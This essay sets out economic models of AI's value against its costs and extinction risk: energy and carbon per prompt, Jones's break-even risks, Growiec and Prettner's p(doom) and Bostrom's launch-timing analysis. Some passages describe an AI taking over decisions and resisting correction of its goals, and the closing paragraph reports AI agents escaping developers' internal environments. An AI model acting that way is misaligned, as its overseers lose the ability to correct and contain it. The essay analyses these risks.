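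Evidence from firms is weaker. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at organisations around the world. About 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. People may overestimate their own gains, or firms may not yet know how to turn saved hours into money. Profit is also an unreliable guide to S. Competition can force firms to pass the whole gain on to customers, leaving profits flat, and a firm can raise its profit by taking customers from a rival without benefiting anyone else.

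Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening without raising more false alarms, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

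Putting that benefit into dollars requires an estimate of deaths prevented. A detection rate doesn't provide one, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screenings are a better sign of whether early detection helps. They were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. If AI prevented one death for every 10,000 women screened, and a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit would be $1,000 per woman, far more than the cost of the electricity.

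### What a prompt and an agent's task cost

Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. Suppose electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), each kWh emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide, and a tonne does $190 of damage. Then:

E = 0.00024 kWh × $0.10 = $0.000024

C = 0.00024 kWh × 400 g × $190 per million g = $0.000018

The energy and carbon costs together are about $0.00004 per prompt, so a billion prompts a day would cost about $15 million a year. An agent task that uses 1,000 times as much energy costs about 4 cents, and a billion of those a day would cost about $15 billion a year.

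Newer inputs change these results less than one might expect. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, compiled 134 published estimates and put a short chat answer at 0.34 Wh and a task given to an agent at 150 Wh, about 440 times as much. Bahi prices electricity at $0.168 per kWh, the average for American homes, which is probably more than a large data centre pays. The average American grid emits 341 grams per kWh, and *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* puts the cost of a tonne emitted in 2025 at $210.

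| | Prompt, round figures | Chat answer, updated | Agent task, round figures | Agent task, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 240 Wh | 150 Wh |
| Electricity price per kWh | $0.10 | $0.168 | $0.10 | $0.168 |
| Carbon dioxide per kWh | 400 g | 341 g | 400 g | 341 g |
| Damage per tonne | $190 | $210 | $190 | $210 |
| Cost of one | $0.00004 | $0.00008 | $0.042 | $0.036 |
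| A billion a day for a year | $15 million | $30 million | $15 billion | $13 billion |

The agent figure is the least certain input. It comes from one heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who describes eight weeks of his own work in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96% of the tokens came from the agent rereading its earlier work, and no developer discloses how much energy that takes. He estimates 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, which works out to a cost of 1.4 to 7 cents.

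Hausfather gave an agent about 20 prompts a day. At the updated prices, a year of that use costs about $260 in electricity and carbon damage, whereas a year of 20 short chat answers a day costs about 60 cents. The median American user values chatbots at about $137 a year, over 200 times the cost of the chat answers but only about half the cost of the agent's work. Someone who uses agents that heavily presumably values them far above the median. Still, energy is negligible in judging whether ordinary chat is worthwhile, but it can be decisive for casual use of agents.

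Google's figure leaves out training. Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 emitted about 10,000 tonnes and that people sent it about 1.4 trillion queries. Training therefore adds about 0.007 grams per query, which is small compared with the updated estimate of 0.12 grams for a chat answer. If few people used a model, training would account for most of its emissions per query.

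Carbon accounting makes a bigger difference. The grids that supply Google's data centres emitted 345 grams per kWh in 2024, but the company reports 94 grams after subtracting the clean power it buys. The lower figure is right for C only if those purchases led to clean plants that would not otherwise exist.

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) separately models an institution's chats, agents and automatic calls, such as code completion, because a few heavy requests pull average energy use above the median. The yearly totals in the table are also limited because demand on a very large scale would push up the price of power. A billion agent tasks a day would use 55 terawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of what all data centres used in 2025.

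### Whether a simpler model would do

The Stanford researchers also ask whether a simpler and cheaper method would bring a similar benefit. A large model can have a positive V and still be the wrong choice if a smaller one has a higher V.

Suppose a company sorts a million customer emails a day. According to Bahi, a short chat answer takes about 150 times the energy of a text classifier, a small program that only assigns labels. At the updated prices, electricity and carbon cost about $81 a day for the chat model and about 55 cents for the classifier. If both sort equally well, the company should use the classifier. But if the chat model sorts 1% more of the emails correctly and each mistake costs 10 cents of staff time, it saves $1,000 a day, which easily justifies the extra energy.

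Hausfather estimates that small models use 5 to 7 times less energy per token than the largest ones. Switching to a small model would save about 3 cents on a typical agent task. A programmer who earns $60 an hour earns that much in about two seconds, so switching loses money if it adds more than two seconds of waiting or fixing errors. For simple searches, the results are equally good, so switching saves money.

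A larger model can save energy over its lifetime. BERT is an early language model that developers adapt to new jobs with a little extra training. The Stanford researchers compared this approach with training a new model for each job, and BERT used less energy overall once developers had adapted it to about 80 jobs.

The Swedish trial tested a specialised image-reading program, so its results support using AI in breast screening but add nothing to S for a chatbot. Lynn Kaack, a public policy researcher, asks in Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* whether society should give a meme generator the same resources as a hurricane forecasting model. A single V for a whole model averages over uses as different as these, so an operator who can price or restrict uses separately should value them separately.

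### Adding a term for catastrophe

The four terms make no explicit place for the chance that a model contributes to a disaster. An assessor could count it as a deduction from S, but the researchers' examples of costs are all environmental, so it is easy to forget. A separate term R(M) makes it visible:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M) − R(M)

Suppose a model brings a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. That is one expected death a year, so if we value a life at $10 million, R is $10 million a year. This is almost as much as the energy and carbon cost of a billion prompts a day in the original example. If the chance is one in a thousand, R is $10 billion a year, close to the cost of a billion agent tasks a day.

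R depends on different choices than C and E do. If people send half as many prompts, C and E halve, but R may barely change, because one malicious user may need only a few hundred prompts. A developer can reduce R by securing the model's weights or blocking help with weapons, using almost no energy. Adding R to the price of each prompt would therefore discourage harmless use and do little to prevent a disaster.

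Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk from a new kind of technology. Raising the estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand multiplies R by a thousand, which matters far more than any plausible error in the price of electricity. The harm in the example is also far smaller than extinction, which a price per life can't account for.

### How far the carbon price can move the answer

Critics of the formula can point out that official estimates of the social cost of carbon have varied widely. According to the journalist Lisa Friedman, the US government used $42 a tonne under President Obama, less than $5 in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. Much of this variation reflects value judgements. Counting only damage inside the United States, instead of worldwide, cuts the figure to about a seventh. For a tonne emitted in 2025, the EPA's value is $130 at a discount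 rate of 2.5% and $360 at 1.5%.

Some of the disagreement is also scientific. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) used natural swings in global temperature and found that 1°C of warming cuts world output by over 20% in the long run, far more than studies of individual countries' temperatures had found. From this they estimated a social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne. Including damage to the oceans raised another model's figure from $51 to $97.20, according to UC San Diego's *Study finds ocean impacts nearly double economic cost of climate change*. Kron uses a much higher figure, about $27,000 a tonne, which counts damage over a million years without discounting it.

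The table applies these values to one agent task of 150 Wh, which emits 51 grams and uses 2.5 cents of electricity.

| Damage per tonne | Basis | Carbon damage, cents | With electricity, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Upper bound in Trump's first term | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| $130 | EPA, 2.5% discount rate | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| $210 | EPA, 2% discount rate | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| $360 | EPA, 1.5% discount rate | 1.8 | 4.4 |
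| $1,200 | Bilal and Känzig | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| $27,000 | Kron | 138 | 141 |

An agent that saves a programmer an hour is worth running at every price in the table. At $1,200, carbon costs more than the electricity, which strengthens the case for cleaner power. Kron's figure would rule out many casual uses of agents, but applying it only to AI would be an unfair comparison, because it would also rule out much of ordinary life. Burning a litre of petrol, for example, emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which would cost over $60 at that price.

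The US government now avoids putting a dollar value on carbon emissions where it can. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told federal agencies that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. The uncertainties he listed include future economic growth, population and the choice of discount rate. They are real, but leaving C out of the total has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is below every estimate here. An agency that distrusts a single figure could publish a range.

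### Harms without a price and effects with many causes

Other harms are difficult to express in dollars. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they described into 14 categories, including discrimination, propaganda and overdependence on AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company that automates its decisions keeps the savings, while the people it discriminates against bear the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave effects such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise out of their estimate of surplus.

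Some of these harms have no price because nobody has measured them. A study could estimate the wages that people lose when a biased hiring model rejects them. But even if the estimate were perfect, many people would object to weighing those losses against the model's benefits, because they think it is wrong for a company to discriminate against applicants however much money it saves. They would rule out models that discriminate and use the formula to rank only the rest.

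When a harm belongs in the total but has no agreed price, an assessor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. If a model's other terms add up to a net benefit of $50 million a year and a million people use it, the harm would have to exceed $50 per user per year. People can often judge whether a loss of privacy is worse than that, even if they couldn't put an exact price on it.

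It can also be hard to work out one model's share of an effect that many models cause together. Carbon is easy to assign because a tonne does almost the same damage whoever emits it, but the cost of a new power line is harder to divide. If a grid has room for only nine data centres, a tenth triggers the whole cost of the line, although all ten use the grid.

Benefits raise the same problem. The $172 billion in surplus is what American users would lose if every chatbot disappeared. If only one disappeared, most of its users would switch to another and lose little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which is consistent with the tools being close substitutes. A developer that counts its market share of the $172 billion as its model's S is therefore probably overstating what that model adds. But adding up what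 each model contributes on its own would understate the industry's value, and could make a very useful industry look almost worthless. As with any baseline, the right figure depends on whether the decision covers one model or all of them.

The Stanford researchers accept much of this. They acknowledge that estimates of many terms can differ by orders of magnitude, but reply that the dollar values matter less than identifying each effect and its relative importance. This reply works well for ordinary chat, where carbon and electricity costs are so small next to the benefits that no mainstream carbon price changes the decision. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because an assessor can't rank R against S without some idea of the probability. At one in a million, R is negligible, but at one in a hundred it is $100 billion a year, more than half the combined surplus of all chatbot users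 in the United States.

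## Trading economic growth and longer lives against the risk of extinction

A price per life can't be extended to extinction, so some economists ask how much better life would have to become, if humanity survives, to justify a given risk of extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built two small models of that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and published a revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in American Economic Review: Insights. The tables below use the 2023 figures. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by Jones's own institute, SIEPR, reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations. They are most useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

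### When to switch the AI off

Imagine a planner who decides for everyone and can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g each year, and there is a yearly chance d that the AI kills everybody. When the planner switches it off, people keep the consumption they have reached and the danger ends. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−dT), so

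expected welfare = e^(−dT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here c₀ is today's consumption and u(c) is a person's welfare from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. Jones simplifies the algebra by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Population size and the discount rate then multiply every term equally, so they cancel.

The planner compares what one more year of AI adds with what it puts at risk. Jones spreads a $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, so each year of life is worth $250,000. He puts average American consumption at about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption. If g is 10%, another year of AI adds $4,000 to each person's consumption in every later year. If d is 1%, each person also loses 1% of the value of every later year, or $2,500. The gain is larger, so the planner goes ahead. If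 d is 2%, the loss is $5,000 and the planner never starts.

In general, the planner continues until

v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ d

where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra dollar and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At 10% growth and 1% risk, g/d is 10. Life starts out worth 6, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for it to be worth 10. At 2% risk, g/d is 5, and life is already worth more than that. The dividing line is a yearly risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

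### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Economists measure this with the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. When someone's consumption doubles, the welfare they get from one more dollar falls to a half if the coefficient is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. The coefficient also measures how averse people are to gambling, because someone who gains little from extra money has little reason to risk what they have to get more.

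With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so total welfare can grow without limit. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total welfare approaches an upper limit.

The coefficient makes a large difference when growth is 10% a year and the annual risk of extinction is 1%. With a coefficient of 1, v equals 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. For v to reach 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a coefficient of 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

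| Coefficient | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, all three planners leave the AI off. Jones fits every version to the same value of life today, so the coefficient affects when planners stop using the AI but not whether they start.

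Two features of this model favour AI. One is that the economy doesn't grow at all unless the AI is running. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With a coefficient just above 1, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and with a higher coefficient no longer runs it at all. This is because AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would also destroy the improvements that would have come without AI.

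Accepting a 4% risk of extinction and then stopping also requires that the planner can switch the AI off and that doing so ends the danger. Neither seems likely once developers have released a model's weights or the economy has come to depend on the AI.

### The break-even risk of a single decision

Jones's other model drops the off switch. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does, and adoption brings a single, immediate chance of extinction. If everyone survives, growth is faster from then on. Call expected lifetime welfare U₀ without the AI and U₁ with it, assuming survival. Adopting is better when (1 − risk) × U₁ is larger than U₀, so

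break-even risk = 1 − U₀ ÷ U₁

U adds up everyone's future welfare, with later years discounted. In the main case the discount rate is 2% a year, half of it from impatience net of births and half from a 1% yearly chance of dying, which gives an average life of 100 years. With a coefficient of 2, welfare in any year is 7 − 1/c. Its discounted total is the ceiling of 7 divided by the discount rate, minus a shortfall that shrinks as the economy grows:

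U₀ = 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

U₁ = 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The second 0.02 in the top line is the ordinary growth rate, and the 0.10 below it is the growth rate with AI. The break-even risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. Jones also calculated this break-even risk for an AI that makes consumption infinite on the first day, and for one that halves mortality.

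| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption barely changes the lower two rows. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life today is worth 6 and can never be worth more than 7, so unlimited wealth can make it only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would close most of that gap within a few generations. When the coefficient is 1 or less, the value of a year of life has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the top row.

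Longer lives don't run into the ceiling, because an extra year at 6 out of 7 is worth as much as the year before it. If mortality falls from 1% a year to 0.5%, the average life lasts 200 years and the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. U₁ rises to 458 and the break-even risk to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from lower mortality. An AI that halved mortality but left growth at 2% would still have a break-even risk of about 26%. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) argues that only the total risk of death matters, whether people die of cancer or of AI.

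The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on medicine, and halving mortality from every cause is a lot to expect. If AI cut mortality by a tenth instead, the break-even risk at a coefficient of 2 would be just under 10%, still twice the figure for growth alone.

The break-even risk also depends on how mortality would change without this AI. Jones assumes it would never improve. If ordinary research, or narrower and safer AI, would halve mortality anyway 20 years later, the break-even risk falls from 29% to about 12%. If the delay is 50 years, it falls to about 20%. Anyone who cites possible cures to justify a large risk of extinction needs to explain why the cures depend on the dangerous system.

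### Giving more weight to future generations

In Jones's second model, someone who cares about people not yet born should be more careful about extinction only if AI doesn't change mortality. Jones lowered the discount rate before deaths from 1% to −0.45%, which is negative because births add people faster than impatience discounts them. The break-even risk for infinite consumption then fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a coefficient of 3. It approaches zero as the total discount rate does. This happens because ordinary growth would eventually bring later generations close to the ceiling anyway, so they would gain little from AI but would never live at all if humanity went extinct.

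When AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. The break-even risk for a coefficient of 2 rises from 30% to 91%, and a coefficient of 3 gives almost the same figure. The total discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Because welfare is divided by that rate, the future with AI comes out about eleven times as valuable, so a one-in-ten chance of reaching it looks worth taking.

Few people would accept that, and much of the result comes from how the model counts people. The birth rate stays fixed, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever. Jones tested the effect of this by imagining a world with a fixed number of births a year, which removes the endless growth. A planner who doesn't discount the future at all would then accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan, because twice as many people alive still counts as twice as good. A planner who looked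 only at average welfare in each year would give longer lives no value, because living longer doesn't raise that average.

According to Houlden, the journal version changed this model by separating the rate at which people discount their own future from the rate at which the planner discounts later generations. By 2025 Jones gave a break-even risk of about 25% for halved mortality, which holds even if the planner doesn't discount later generations. Suppose people discount their own future at 1% a year and have a 1% yearly chance of dying. A lifetime is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of welfare. Halving mortality raises it to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. Every generation gains by a third, and a 25% chance of losing everything cancels that gain, however many generations the planner counts. The 25% figure is therefore much more robust than the 91% figure, though it still depends on AI being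 the only route to longer lives.

### Scenarios in which the planner refuses

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions with a similar method. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. They assume that growth takes off only if such an AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back. Extinction can follow if the AI's goals are wrong from the start. It can also come later, if the goals seemed right but had a flaw and the AI won't let anyone correct them. They write the chance of disaster as

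p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong at that point, and p₄ that it resists correction later. Setting all four to one half gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

Their preferred case has a coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and annual growth of 30% with the AI and 1.75% without it.

| How extinction might come | The planner develops the AI only if |
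|---|---|
| Certain, at a known date | the date is at least 196 years after the takeover |
| A single chance at the takeover | the chance is below 0.28% |
| A 0.003% chance at the takeover and a further chance 50 years later | the later chance is below 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that rises with consumption up to a ceiling | the ceiling is below about 0.009% a year |
| A yearly risk that keeps rising with consumption | never |

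A planner's discount rate can explain the seemingly inconsistent choice to accept certain extinction in 196 years but refuse a 0.3% chance of it now. At a rate of 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.3% of the total value of the future, so losing all of it for certain is as bad as a 0.3% chance of losing everything today. At a rate of 0.2%, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were more than 3,500 years away.

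Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. In their tables, this is true for a coefficient of 1, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the break-even risk from 45% to 88%. But at their preferred coefficient of 1.5, the same change lowers the break-even risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. This matches Jones's finding that, for AI that doesn't lengthen lives, patience raises the acceptable risk only if growth can keep adding to well-being without limit.

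The 0.28% is harder to defend. Jones's main case, recalculated with a coefficient of 1.5, has a break-even risk of about 10%. The gap comes mostly from how each analysis values a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero where consumption falls to a subsistence minimum, and they don't fit their welfare measure to what people pay to avoid dying. Their results match a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. A year of life is then worth some 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. With a value of six and everything else unchanged, their break-even risk would be around 16%. The "never" in the last row would also no longer always hold, since a planner with more to gain from growth would accept a slow enough rise in danger.

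The later rows of the table are still useful because Jones allows for only a single chance of extinction, at the outset. A society that survives the first years of a powerful AI may still face a risk that grows with everything the AI builds, and a planner who counted only the initial risk would approve too many projects. Growiec and Prettner also consider whether AI might protect humanity from other threats, such as asteroids or engineered pandemics. They think the benefit is small, because humanity could expect to survive natural dangers for at least a few hundred thousand years.

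### One planner and known odds

All of these calculations assume that one person who cares about everybody makes the decision. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that adjusts the second model, calls the assumption of a collective decision "a big if". Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to decide.

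Letting developers decide can leave the public much worse off. Suppose the developers have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1 and the public has a coefficient of 2. The developers run the AI for 40 years and consider the one-in-three risk of extinction well worth taking. For the public, expected welfare falls from 6 to about 4.7, which is 22% lower than if the AI were never switched on. The two sides disagree even though neither is wrong about the facts. Differences in income can divide people in the same way, because an extra $1,000 means more to a poor person.

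The planner is also assumed to know g and d, but nobody knows either. Jones calls his values for d "completely made up", yet the planner would run the AI for 40 years if d were 1% and not at all if it were 2%. A planner with a coefficient of 1 who thought the two values equally likely would run the AI for about seven and a half years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. That choice would be wrong under either value, but it is the best one available without more information.

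Estimates of the total risk are even further apart. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The list comes from PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, and the figures cover different periods and different kinds of disaster. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average forecast in March 2026 gave a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with about three percentage points due to AI. Taken at face value, 3% is below Jones's break-even risk for 10% growth if the coefficient is 2 and above it if the coefficient is 3. People who accept that forecast could therefore still reach different decisions if they disagree about the coefficient.

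Growth is also uncertain, and Jones (2026) has become more cautious about how soon it will come in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do, to hold the economy back until machines can do nearly all of them. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so Jones estimates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only 2% richer. Harm can come much faster, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

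Delayed or smaller growth gains weaken the case for adoption. In the second model with a coefficient of 2, if growth stays at 2% for twenty years after adoption before jumping to 10%, the break-even risk drops from 4.9% to 2.3%, because the planner takes the whole risk at adoption but waits two decades for the reward. If AI raises growth only to 4%, the break-even risk is 2.5%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility of delaying adoption to make AI safer, which could justify starting later.

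A planner who knew all the odds would still need to decide what counts as success. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* argues that consumption, total welfare and survival leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. In Jones's models, a future in which people are rich and long-lived but have permanently lost control to machines counts as a success. Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of power as doom. A planner who agrees with them should compare the break-even risk with the combined chance of extinction or permanent loss of power, which is higher than the chance of extinction alone.

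### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Either way, each person has a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that the break-even risks would be lower if they are right. The large gambles in his tables depend on this equivalence, because the tables compare a chance of extinction with separate deaths from cancer and heart disease.

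In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use births to explain one difference between a person's death and human extinction. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying, M the yearly chance of human extinction and b the birth rate. People who care only about themselves discount the future at roughly m + M, so they weigh the two risks equally. People who care equally about their descendants discount it at roughly m + M − b. If births replace deaths, b cancels m and only M remains, because children can carry on a family after one member dies but not after extinction.

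The calculation also implies that a society has less reason to invest in preventing disaster if it believes extinction is likely, because a higher M (the yearly risk of extinction) makes it discount the future more. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years if M is 0.1% a year but only about 100 if it is 1%, which leaves less to protect. The argument applies best to dangers that people can't remove. If a single programme could bring M close to zero for good, a high M would be a strong reason to pay for it.

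The equivalence also depends on the population never recovering. In Jones's second model the population grows at a fixed rate, so if a tenth of people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller, but real populations can recover. If the gap closed by 5% a year and the planner discounted at 2%, the loss from the deaths of a tenth of humanity would be less than a third of the loss from a 10% chance of extinction. A planner who counts extinction as three times as bad as the same number of separate deaths should divide the break-even risks by three. The break-even risk then falls from 29% to about 10% with mortality halved, and from 4.9% to 1.6% with growth alone.

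## Choosing when to proceed and how much to spend on safety

A planner can use a break-even risk to decide between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Most real decisions also allow waiting, and safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. But during the wait, people will continue to die of diseases that the AI might have cured.

The option to wait lowers the risk worth taking today. In Jones's model of a single, permanent decision, a planner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction for 10% growth. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the planner should adopt AI immediately only if the risk is below about 1.6%. At 4%, adopting now is still better than never adopting, but the best choice is to wait 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 1.3%.

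### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. His calculation counts only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

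In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If better medicine raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

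### How long to wait

Both cutoffs compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the planner choose a date. While people wait, each has a yearly chance m₀ of dying, which he sets at 1 in 40. After a successful launch it drops to m₁, or 1 in 1,400. Safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the planner launches when

risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

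If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At a 19% risk, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about two points. A planner who starts at a risk of 20% therefore waits eight months, and one who starts at 50% waits 9.4 years.

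The table gives Bostrom's delays for three starting risks, first without discounting and then with future years of life discounted at 3% a year.

| Risk removed each year | 20% risk | 20%, discounted | 50% risk | 50%, discounted | 80% risk | 80%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 29 years | 14 years | 76 years |
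| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch. In the undiscounted column for a 50% risk, if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting a year gains half a percentage point but loses more than one, so the planner launches at once. If research removes 90% a year, the risk falls to about 1% in 20 months, and further waiting gains little. Long waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, when each year brings a worthwhile gain but the work takes many years.

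Discounting lengthens many of the waits because it reduces the present value of the longer life a successful launch would bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the cutoff drops from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 72%. Bostrom then adds diminishing returns to extra years of life, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from health economics. Someone with that coefficient would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying now. With all three changes, a planner who starts at a 50% risk and removes 10% of the remaining risk each year waits 8.4 years and then accepts a 21% chance that everyone dies.

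### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything a person can, because they can then study the real system and use it to help with the research. In one set of scenarios, research reduces risk at a rate of 5% a year before AGI exists. The rate jumps to 70% a year for the first 3.6 months afterwards, falls to 25% for the next year, returns to 5% for five years and then settles at 2%. This table shows the best length of pause between having AGI and deploying it widely, for different levels of risk today.

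| Years until AGI | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The figure of 1.3 years recurs because the fast progress ends at that point. By then research has removed nearly half the risk, whereas 1.3 years of work before AGI would have removed about 6%. A planner who can also bring AGI forward often does better by doing so. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 50%, the planner would build it immediately and launch it after 1.3 years instead of 6.3. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this reasoning, six weeks spent studying a finished system are more valuable than a delay before training, such as Anthropic's in 2026.

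The advice depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. It also requires developers to contain a dangerous system while they study it. In his model the catastrophe can happen only at launch, but in 2026 AI agents escaped from developers' internal environments before they were widely deployed. He tests a version in which near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate. With a 20% risk and AGI five years away, the pause then shrinks from 9.4 months to 3.6. That version fixes the date AGI arrives, so readers can't use it to judge whether a later arrival would be better.

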